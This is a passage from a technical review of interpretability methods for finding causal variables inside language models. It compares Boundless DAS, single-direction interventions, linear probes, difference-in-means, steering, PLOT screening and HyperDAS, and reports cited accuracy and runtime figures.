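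where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in differential binary masking (DBM). The weight is close to 1 well inside the block and close to 0 well outside it. The intervention mixes the rotated coordinates in these proportions:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(M \odot R h_s + (1-M)\odot R h_b\big).$$

Here $R$ is the full rotation matrix, and gradient descent trains it together with the boundaries. The temperature $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 50, a coordinate 50 places inside one boundary and far from the other has a weight of 0.73, so a small shift in the boundary changes the weights of many coordinates and the loss has a useful gradient for training the boundary. At 0.1, a coordinate just one place inside has a weight above 0.999. For the final evaluation, the researchers round all weights to 0 or 1.

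Boundless DAS applies a rotation and then a mask. The mask is much simpler than DBM's because Boundless DAS learns only where each block begins and ends, rather than a separate weight for every feature. Requiring a block does not limit which subspaces the method can find, because the rotation can move any direction to any position.

The training objective in *Interpretability at Scale* contains only the cross-entropy loss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a penalty on the boundary to favour the smallest subspace that works. Its causal variable has two values, indicating whether an input belongs to a low or a high frequency band. IIA was 1.00 in every model. Even with the penalty, the method used about 29 of 512 dimensions for this variable in Pythia-70m and about 12 of 2,048 in the larger Pythia-1.4b.

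### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, then gives a price. Alpaca answers 85% of these questions correctly.

The researchers compared four high-level causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly. They trained on 20,000 examples and searched seven layers at each token from the price onwards. The table gives the best IIA over all sites and three runs, next to the approximate IIA of a random rotation.

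| High-level causal model | Variable to swap | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary models match the network much better than the others. They are compatible because the first leaves out one of the second's two variables. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the 85% task accuracy because a swap sometimes leads the network to the right answer on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

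One of their examples shows how the test distinguishes the comparison from the price. The base has limits of \$2.50 and \$7.50 and a price of \$1.50. The source has limits of \$3.50 and \$8.50 and a price of \$9.50. The answer is no for both. Copying only "the price is above the lower limit" from the source should change the base's answer to yes, because \$1.50 is already below the base's upper limit. If the swap transferred the whole price, the base's price would become \$9.50, above its upper limit, and the answer would stay no.

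High scores appeared first a few tokens after the price, around layer 10, and then at the last token in later layers. Scores at the tokens in between were low. The researchers infer that the network finishes the comparisons at the earlier site and then copies the results to the last token, where it produces the answer.

#### Transfer tests

The researchers then kept the learned rotation fixed and changed the task. A rotation trained with limits of \$5.49 and \$8.49 worked equally well with limits of \$2.51 and \$5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. Adding 20 unrelated sentences, one at a time, in front of the instruction gave a best IIA of 0.83, close to the 0.86 without them. So did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

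Changing the answer words did reduce IIA at the last token in the top layers, so the subspaces there probably hold the words "yes" and "no" rather than the comparison. Without the transfer test, these sites would have looked as convincing as the earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues also separated the questions that Alpaca answered correctly from those it got wrong. With the two-boundary model, the best IIA was 0.88 on the correct ones and 0.71 on the wrong ones, and the high scores appeared at similar sites. They suggest that Alpaca may use the same mechanism for both groups and narrowly miss the right answer on the questions it gets wrong.

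#### Controls

At a site where the learned rotation had an IIA of 0.83, a random rotation with the same boundaries had 0.53. This shows that swapping just any subspace of that size would not work, but the comparison doesn't control for training, because only the learned rotation was trained to produce the predicted answers.

A stricter control applies the whole training procedure to an untrained network. On a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% at some tokens, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). It could also find subspaces that made the random network favour the words "dog" and "give". But IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test, and also when the researchers applied the rotation to a second random network. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence for the boundary variables in Alpaca than the original IIA alone.

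The subspaces were still large. In successful runs, each variable occupied 5 to 10% of the hidden vector, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions, although the variable has only two values. The entailment experiment showed that a subspace with many dimensions can contain more than the intended variable.

### A single direction

Linguistic studies often fix $k$ at 1. $W$ then has one column, $w$, and the intervention becomes

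$$h' = h_b + \big(w^{\top}(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w.$$

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) introduced this version in *CausalGym*, a collection of 29 linguistic tests. In one test, the base begins "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and the source begins "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". They use one direction because the variables in their tests have only two values and earlier work suggests that networks represent such concepts linearly. A probe for two classes also gives one direction, so they can compare it fairly with DAS.

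Instead of IIA, they measure how much the swap changes the odds between the two words. If "is" and "are" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the swap and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the odds change by a factor of 9 × 4 = 36, and the score is the natural logarithm of 36, about 3.6. A score of 0 means no effect. Unlike IIA, this score can be high even if the answer stays the same. A swap that lowers the probability of "is" from 0.999 to 0.6 scores about 6.5, although "is" remains the more likely word.

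Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used the method to test whether different kinds of sentence share a mechanism. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb, so the sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have the same kind of gap. The researchers learned a direction in Pythia models from one construction and applied it to others.

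The directions transferred much better across the seven constructions than to two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same next words as the gap sentences but no gap, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely should have worked there too. Transfer was weaker when the missing object changed from a person to a thing, which suggests the directions also depended on features of the particular sentences.

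Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, argue that such studies had not tested enough for this dependence. They trained DAS on one vocabulary and tested it on another that shared no words with the first. DAS results varied considerably between the two vocabularies. But swapping the complete outputs of network components, which needs no training, gave consistent results.

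In response, a later study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026), added a test with new next words. It covered three grammatical phenomena, fifteen languages and four models. Directions learned in one language also worked in others, especially those with similar grammar. The researchers could test the new words for two of the three phenomena, and transfer generally remained above the controls. This makes it less likely that the directions only promote particular words, although the study did not repeat Kumon and Yanaka's test with an entirely new vocabulary.

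#### What one direction assumes

With $k$ fixed at 1, a swap can bring in much less other information, such as the identities of two words. But fixing $k$ at 1 also assumes that changing the causal variable always moves the hidden vector along the same line. This holds in the two-neuron example because raising $x$ by 1 adds $(1,1)$ whatever $y$ is. If it added $(1,1)$ when $y=0$ and $(1,0)$ when $y=1$, no single direction would work for both values of $y$, even though $x$ has only two values.

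A single direction can capture a variable with three values only if the network represents those values along a line. If they form a triangle, the differences between them point in different directions. DAS with a larger $k$ can handle a triangle, but it still requires a flat subspace, a requirement that non-linear extensions remove.

However, one direction can represent degrees. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied sentences that vary in acceptability. Most people accept "I know what he looked down and saw", for example, but not "I know what she baked cookies and won". The researchers learned a direction from the most clearly acceptable and unacceptable sentences, then measured where 33 types of sentence fell along it. Sentences that the language models treated as partly acceptable tended to fall in between, although training had used only the extremes.

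Even when a direction succeeds, the variable may have values the researcher did not propose. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give the example of grammatical number. English has singular and plural, and Arabic also has a dual for exactly two things. A direction learned from English might transfer poorly to Arabic because of the dual, but the method would not show that the dual was the cause.

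## Finding a direction with a probe

Training a probe requires only recorded hidden vectors and their labels. Unlike DAS, it doesn't require predicted outputs or running the network after each swap. A researcher can still test the probe's direction with the same swap that DAS uses.

### Two directions from the same labels

A *linear probe* for the carry $C$ estimates the probability of a carry from the hidden vector $h$:

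$$P(C=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true labels, often with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. A probe for a variable with more than two values has one weight vector per value.

The *difference in means* requires no training. The researcher averages the hidden vectors of the inputs with a carry, does the same for those without, and subtracts:

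$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

Scaled to length 1, either vector can take the place of the direction that DAS learns in the one-direction swap.

The two directions can differ even when they come from the same data. Suppose two neurons hold $h = (C+t,\; t)$, where $t$ is an unrelated quantity that varies widely. A probe can recover the carry $C$ exactly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference in means is $(1,0)$, because $t$ has the same average with and without a carry. The base below has $C=1$ and $t=0$, so a perfect swap from a source without a carry would give $C=0$ and $t=0$.

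| Direction | Source with $C=0,\ t=0$ | Source with $C=0,\ t=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $C=0,\ t=0$ | $C=2,\ t=0$ |
| Probe | $C=0,\ t=0.5$ | $C=0,\ t=0.5$ |

The difference in means is the right direction for changing the carry but not for reading it, because the component along it also depends on $t$. The probe's direction is right for reading the carry, but moving the vector along it disturbs $t$. No single direction works perfectly for every pair here, so any direction DAS found would also be a compromise. But because DAS learns from the network's outputs, it could find the probe's direction if the later layers ignored $t$. The probe finds that direction whether or not the later layers use $t$.

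### Information the network does not use

A probe can recover information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), the same as from a network trained on mixed tenses.

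Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When networks trained on ordinary data started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A network can thus inherit information that its task never requires. The probes in this study had a hidden layer and so were not linear, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

A probe's direction may also mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE features by how well they align with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the network's output is to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more often than switching off the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe.

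### Control tasks

Even high accuracy on new inputs may come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. If the hidden vector identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity with random labels. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

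They applied this to ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Randomly dropping inputs during training, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

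Selectivity can also change a conclusion about which layer best represents a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

However, the control score also depends on the network that produced the hidden vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights. More importantly for locating a causal variable, a control task involves no intervention, so it cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues' probe detected tense even though the network's task did not require it, and memorising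 words cannot explain this result because they kept the relevant words in the training and test sets separate.

### CausalGym

These objections concern what a probe's accuracy proves and leave open whether its direction works in an intervention. *CausalGym* tests this by applying the same swap along directions from probes, DAS and other methods, on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

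Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of the benchmark's 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, an existing collection of grammar tests, and added one on gendered pronouns. The tasks fall into five groups:

- **Agreement** (4 tasks): "The guard that the customers hated" takes "is", and "The guards that the customers hated" takes "are".
- **Licensing** (7 tasks): words such as "any" and "ever" need a negation earlier in the sentence.
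- **Garden paths** (6 tasks): a comma or another small change alters how the reader should parse the sentence.
- **Gross syntactic state** (4 tasks): a sentence that opens with "While" needs a second clause.
- **Long-distance dependencies** (8 tasks): "what" or "who" early in a sentence leaves a gap later on.

Both sentences in a pair are grammatical and differ only in the feature under test. The researchers train each method on 400 examples and test it on 100 new ones. They compare DAS, probes, the difference in means, and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for how the vectors vary within each class. Two other methods use no labels: the first principal component, and the line between the centres of two automatically found clusters. The baseline is a random direction.

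The score is the log odds-ratio, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. At each layer, the researchers take the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then average these values over layers. DAS came first on every model, probes second and the difference in means third. The two methods without labels did worse, and linear discriminant analysis barely beat the random direction. On the largest model, the average score for DAS corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 31 for probes.

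#### Controlling for expressive power

DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the network's outputs, so it might create an effect instead of finding one. To check this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two possible next words with "dog" and "give" and ran every method again. Their version of selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on this control task.

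| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

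In models with 160 million parameters or more, probes are more selective than DAS, but the control affects the two methods differently. DAS learns a new direction that promotes "dog" and "give". A probe is trained only on the class labels, which the control doesn't change, so it returns the same direction as before, and its control score is that direction's accidental effect on two irrelevant words. The control therefore confirms that DAS can create effects, as it did in the untrained LLaMA model, but not that the direction DAS found for "is" and "are" is wrong.

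A comparison with the full-vector baseline on the 31-million-parameter model also suggests that part of DAS's lead is artificial. Swapping the whole hidden vector had an average effect of 2.44, and probes had a similar effect of 2.22. DAS reached 5.82 by changing the vector along a single line. The full swap inserts a vector that the network produces for the source sentence, so DAS can exceed it only by combining the two sentences' vectors into one that neither sentence produces. The gap varied by task. For agreement across the clause "that the customers hated", the effects were 4.44 for DAS, 3.95 for probes and 4.02 for the full swap. For one of the "any" tasks, they were 5.16, 2.04 and 2.09, respectively.

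The choice of method may matter less for finding the right site. On two tasks in the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS had larger effects than probes, but the methods largely agreed on which positions mattered at each layer. In one of these tasks, the information that the subject is negated moves from the subject to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and then to the main verb, where the network uses it to predict "any".

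#### Regularisation

The effect of a probe's direction also depends on the penalty placed on the probe's weights during training. On the 70-million-parameter model, the average effect rose from 1.72 without a penalty to 2.70 with a strong penalty on the squared weights. A penalty on their absolute size, which pushes most weights to zero, lowered it to 0.75 or less. Arora and colleagues do not establish why. Part of the reason may be that a stronger squared penalty moves the probe's direction towards the difference in means, and away from directions that separate the classes but are not the ones along which the variable changes.

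A later study, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), compares probes with DAS on Llama-2-7B by swapping the component that represents a birth year and checking whether the decade in the network's output changes to match. It concludes that unregularised probes favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

A probe could miss a variable that occupies several dimensions, so *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit problems. The additional dimensions did not help isolate the carry. On held-out problems, the learned swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

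### Steering with probe directions

Other comparisons of probes and SAEs use *steering*. The researcher adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the hidden vector, or sets a feature to a chosen high value, rather than copying a value from a source input, and then checks whether a concept appears in the model's text. Steering does not use a high-level causal model to predict the output. A direction can make a model write about coffee even if the model does not represent any intermediate quantity along it, so successful steering does not locate a causal variable.

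Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, steered four language models towards ten topics, such as coffee and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts. Their probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on training and test data. But probes and SAEs needed much larger changes to the hidden vector than the logit lens did to make the model mention a topic. The logit lens takes its directions from the matrix the model uses to score next words. The researchers think the probes had learned accidental regularities in their training sentences. The test also favoured the logit lens, because its directions correspond to single words and success meant that the topic word appeared. Asking the model to mention the topic gave more coherent text than any of the interventions.

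*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests concept detection and steering with 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, another language model rates how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The overall steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

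| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Probes and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen, since adding $(1,0)$ changes only the carry while adding $(1,-1)$ also changes $t$. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. In *CausalGym*, which tests swaps, probes did better than the difference in means, so the method that steers better may not be the better one for swaps.

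Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score for SAEs. They matched SAE features to the topic tags of Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sets of topics, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. They also checked each feature's effect on the output when selecting features, but skipping this check made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they predicted the tags were therefore often effective for steering, which is evidence that decodable information can also be causal.

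None of these studies checks whether steering one concept also changes others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) test this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Probes identified these concepts considerably better than SAE features did, even when two concepts were moderately correlated in the training data. Above a correlation of about 0.5, most methods, including probes, performed worse. For example, a probe for the carry may partly learn the last digit if it is trained on problems where the carry usually accompanies a large last digit.

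The researchers then steered individual SAE features, but not the probes' directions. Most features had responded to only one concept, yet steering them changed several. With a standard SAE on Pythia-70M, a feature's effect on its own concept was on average only 0.30 times its combined effect on the others. The researchers measured these effects with probes at the model's last layer, which may detect some changes that don't affect the text the model writes.

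## The cost of the search

Researchers usually know neither the site nor the number of directions. If they knew both, they could train and test a single rotation. Instead, they need computation to find the site, choose how many dimensions to swap, and train the mask or rotation. A mask over dictionary features also requires building the dictionary first.

### Why the costs multiply

In DAS, the first three costs multiply. A rotation trained at layer 10 is of no use at layer 11, and the best 16 directions need not be among the best 32, so each combination of site and size needs its own training run:

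$$\text{total time} = \text{variables} \times \text{sites} \times \text{sizes} \times \text{starting points} \times \text{time per run}.$$

A search over two causal variables, 26 layers, ten sizes, one token position and one starting point takes 520 runs. Examining five token positions raises the total to 2,600.

A mask doesn't require a sweep over sizes, because training determines how many features to swap. A researcher who adds a sparsity penalty may still have to try several values of its coefficient. A probe takes even less compute than a mask, because one pass over the inputs records the hidden vectors at every site.

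Boundless DAS, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses, learns the subspace sizes along with the rotation, so researchers don't have to try each size separately. But they still have to search over sites, and in the Alpaca study Wu and colleagues searched seven layers and many tokens. Each run took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU, and all the experiments took about two weeks on 16 A100s.

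Each run also becomes larger. Standard DAS can train just the $k$ directions it will swap, whereas Boundless DAS trains a full rotation because the number of directions needed isn't known in advance. For Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional hidden vector, the rotation has 16.8 million entries, while a mask over its neurons has 4,096. The rotation grows with the square of the vector's length, so treating ten of Alpaca's tokens as a single vector would require about 1.7 billion entries, too many for an A100 with the training method Wu and colleagues used.

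Learning a subspace's size doesn't guarantee that it will be small. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* screened four layers and two token positions for the carry in each version of the model. The selected subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions, about half the hidden vector, and swapping them still rarely produced the predicted answer.

Using an SAE moves much of the compute to an initial training stage. Training requires a large collection of hidden vectors but no causal variable, so the same dictionary can be reused for every variable sought at that layer. If building the dictionaries takes compute $D$, a mask search takes $M$ per variable and a DAS search takes $R$, the dictionaries save compute overall once the number of variables exceeds $D/(R-M)$. A researcher studying a model with public SAEs needs only $M$ per variable, while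 a new model first requires training an SAE for every layer in the search. Principal components are also reusable within a task, and computing them takes a few hundred hidden vectors and no gradient descent.

### PLOT: screening before training

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), short for "progressive localization via optimal transport", avoids most of the training runs by first testing which sites behave like the causal variable. It compares the effects of swaps inside the network with the effects of interventions on the high-level causal model. This comparison needs no gradients.

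#### Effect signatures

An *effect signature* is a list of numbers describing how an intervention changes the output. In the multiple-choice question, the right answer, pink, is fourth and has the letter D. In the source, pink is third and has the letter F. Setting the *position* to its source value changes the high-level causal model's answer from D to C, so the effect is −1 for D, +1 for C and 0 for every other letter. Setting the *letter* to its source value gives −1 for D and +1 for F.

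The researchers swap the hidden vector at each candidate site and record how the network's scores for the 26 letters change. A site whose swap lowers D's score and raises C's resembles the position variable. They do this for 200 pairs of inputs, grouped by whether the two inputs differ in the order of the answers, in the letters, or in both. Within each group, they average the effects, subtract the mean over the 26 letters and scale the result to length 1. They then join the three resulting vectors into a signature of 78 numbers for each causal variable and each site.

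#### Matching by optimal transport

*Optimal transport* is a method for moving a quantity from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. Here, it distributes weight from causal variables to sites. If $c_{ij}$ measures how much the signature of variable $i$ differs from that of site $j$, the method looks for the non-negative weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, c_{ij},$$

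subject to constraints on how much weight each variable sends and each site receives. An additional smoothing term allows a fast algorithm to solve the problem. A large $\Pi_{ij}$ marks site $j$ as a good candidate for variable $i$.

Standard optimal transport requires every site to receive its share of the weight, so with two variables and 26 layers, most of the weight goes to layers that hold neither variable. In all five runs on Gemma-2-2B, it selected layer 6 for the position variable, although swapping the full vector there gave an IIA of 0. Unbalanced transport, which can leave sites unmatched, selected layer 17 or 19, where the same swap gave an IIA between 0.69 and 0.78.

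#### From coarse to fine

The search first treats each layer's whole hidden vector at the last token as one site. For each variable, the researchers take the six layers with the most weight, test a full-vector swap at each on a separate set of *calibration* pairs, and keep the best layer. They can then train DAS at that layer, a method called PLOT-guided DAS.

Alternatively, they can continue without gradient descent. They divide the chosen vector into blocks of neurons or principal components, match these blocks to the variables in the same way, and change the $K$ blocks with the most weight:

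$$h' = h_b + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j P_j (h_s - h_b).$$

$P_j$ keeps only the part of the difference in block $j$, and the weights $w_j$ of the selected blocks sum to 1. The calibration pairs determine $K$ and the strength $\lambda$.

This last formula isn't always an interchange intervention. With one block and $\lambda = 1$, it copies the source value exactly, but on the multiple-choice task the researchers tried strengths up to 30 with at most five blocks. In one run on a small network, reported in the paper's first version (May 2026), calibration selected a single neuron and a strength of 7.4. If that neuron was 0 on the base and 1 on the source, the intervention set it to 7.4, a value neither input produces. PLOT-guided DAS avoids this problem because it copies source values along the learned directions.

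### Results on multiple choice

Chang and colleagues compared the methods on *MIB*'s multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and hidden vectors of 2,304 dimensions. The table shows the results from the October 2026 revision. Accuracy is the average IIA for two causal variables, the position of the right answer (the "answer pointer") and its letter (the "answer token").

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes |
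|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT alone, principal components | 0.861 | 68 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT alone, neurons | 0.833 | 49 |
| Mask over SAE features | 0.756 | 15 |
| Mask over neurons | 0.725 | 14 |

PLOT-guided DAS is two percentage points less accurate than full DAS and takes a twentieth of the time. PLOT without DAS is also faster than full DAS, but it is slower than any of the trained masks and, with principal components, hardly more accurate than the mask. Avoiding gradient descent doesn't by itself make a search fast, since PLOT still has to run the network on many candidate swaps.

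The results differ greatly between the two variables, which the averages don't show. The principal-component mask scored higher than full DAS on the answer token (0.944 versus 0.870) but lower on the answer pointer (0.770 versus 0.922).

The score on the answer token indicates little about how well a method isolates a variable. A full-vector swap at layer 24 scored about 0.97, more than either method, because the last token's hidden vector largely determines the output so late in the network. In the May version, which didn't limit how many dimensions DAS could swap, full DAS scored 0.968 on the answer token. In the run whose settings the researchers list, it had selected all 2,304 dimensions at layer 24, which is equivalent to the full-vector swap. The revised experiment limited DAS to 1,152 dimensions, half the vector.

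The answer pointer is a more informative case because the full-vector swap reached at most 0.78 in the layers that PLOT selected. To reach 0.922, DAS had to separate the position from other information. The mask's 0.770 is no better than the best of those swaps.

### Where the 510 minutes go

For each of the two variables, full DAS tried ten sizes between 16 and 1,152 at all 26 layers, for a total of 520 rotations. PLOT-guided DAS tried the same ten sizes at only one layer per variable, or 20 rotations. Each rotation in full DAS took a little under a minute on average. At that rate, 20 rotations take about 20 minutes, which leaves about 5 minutes of the PLOT-guided runtime for screening. Almost all of the difference in runtime comes from the number of layers searched.

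The comparison with masks is less direct because the paper's appendix lists no search grid for them. With one size per layer, DAS would have needed 52 rotations, which would have taken about 51 minutes. Full DAS took 495 minutes longer than the principal-component mask, and trying ten sizes instead of one accounts for about 459 of those minutes, or 93%. If the researchers trained one mask per layer and variable, each mask took about 17 seconds, so a rotation would have taken over three times as long to train as a mask. These estimates assume that all rotations take equally long, which is only roughly true because training stops early when it no longer improves the result.

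A researcher who already knew the right layer and size could train both rotations in about two minutes. The runs are independent, so the full search could also finish much sooner with enough GPUs, though the total computation would stay the same.

By the same figures, how much time SAEs save depends on the method they replace. The SAE mask took as long as the principal-component mask, which suggests that the 15 minutes exclude the time spent training the SAEs. If training SAEs for all layers took 1,000 GPU hours, the SAE mask would save about 248 minutes per variable compared with full DAS, and would make up for the training time after about 240 variables. Compared with PLOT-guided DAS, it would save only 5 minutes per variable and would need 12,000 variables to do so.

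### Does the transport step matter?

On the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues replaced optimal transport with simpler ways of matching variables to neurons. Weighting each candidate site according to its IIA on the 200 fitting pairs reached 0.853 in 24 minutes, against 0.833 in 49 minutes for the standard version of PLOT. Comparing signatures by cosine similarity reached 0.800 in 16 minutes. PLOT did best, at 0.862 in 41 minutes, with a different signature that records how strongly each swap changes the output but not which letters it favours.

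The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the transport step seems less important than the screening itself. Searching in stages matters much more. Matching blocks of neurons across all layers at once lowered accuracy from 0.833 to 0.596 and increased the time from 49 to 113 minutes. The one-stage search scored below 0.01 with the signature that had done best in two stages.

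### Smaller networks

On the equality task that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to introduce DAS, PLOT took 3.9 seconds and DAS took 184. In the May version, PLOT took 4.4 seconds and DAS took 131, and they were almost equally accurate (0.991 and 0.995). DAS tried all 16 subspace sizes at each of three layers for both variables, which required 96 rotations, while PLOT matched all 48 neurons in one calculation.

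Binary addition was harder. A small recurrent network read two four-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time, and the causal variables were its three internal carries. PLOT correctly matched each carry to the hidden vector that follows the relevant pair of bits. In the October version, PLOT-guided DAS was about 3.6 times faster than full DAS, with comparable accuracy. The May version gives details for a network with 16-dimensional hidden vectors:

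| Method | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAS (60 rotations) | 0.984 | 211 |
| PLOT-guided DAS (15 rotations) | 0.974 | 64 |
| PLOT alone, principal components | 0.941 | 32 |
| PLOT alone, neurons | 0.832 | 34 |

The time again increases with the number of rotations, and the advantage of screening grows with the number of sites. The scores on both small tasks are also stricter than those on multiple choice, because they average over pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it unchanged, whereas the multiple-choice pairs all change it.

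### What screening can miss

Swapping a full vector can fail at a site where swapping only a subspace would succeed. If a hidden vector holds both the carry and the last digit of the answer, swapping the whole vector turns 42 into 37, instead of the 32 predicted from changing the carry alone. A screen based on full-vector swaps would rank this site low, even though DAS might separate the two variables there.

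*PLOT-DAS*, an independent submission to *MIB*, suggests that site selection sometimes fails. It trained rotations at two to six sites per task, compared with 72 for the DAS baseline. On five of the eleven tasks scored by IIA, its results were within the baseline's variation between runs. It did worse on others, including facts about cities, and the submission's notes attribute that shortfall partly to poor site selection when a question has many possible answers.

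Not all of the submission's high scores came from learned rotations. One of the highest, 0.999 for the answer token on a set of science questions, came from a site at layer 25 that the search had not selected, where the evaluation code applied its default swap. The learned rotations at the selected sites scored between 0.04 and 0.79.

### HyperDAS: one network that proposes the intervention

PLOT still trains a separate rotation for each variable. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one *hypernetwork*, a network whose output determines the intervention on another network. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the hidden vectors of Llama 3 8B on the base and source inputs, then selects which tokens to swap and in which subspace.

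To choose the tokens, the hypernetwork gives every pair of a base token and a source token a weight between 0 and 1. With "Vienna is in" as the base and "I love Paris" as the source, it should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris" and leave the other base tokens alone. To choose the subspace, it starts from a set of trained orthonormal directions and reflects them with the matrix

$$H = I - \frac{2vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v},$$

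where it computes the vector $v$ from the description and the two inputs. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions stay orthonormal. Each attribute can have its own subspace without a separately trained rotation.

HyperDAS replaces the search over tokens, but not the searches over layers and sizes. Sun and colleagues trained it one layer at a time and reported the best result from layers 10 to 15. They also tried sizes from 32 to 2,048 before choosing 128.

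HyperDAS was tested on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. The *disentangle score* is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the targeted attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate hypernetwork for each kind of entity and 80.7% with one for all five. The comparison method, multi-task DAS, scored 76.0%. It learns a rotation from both kinds of test but always swaps the network's state at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS swapped the state at more than one token in 53% of cases, so part of its lead may come from changing more of the network's state.

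#### Memory and computation

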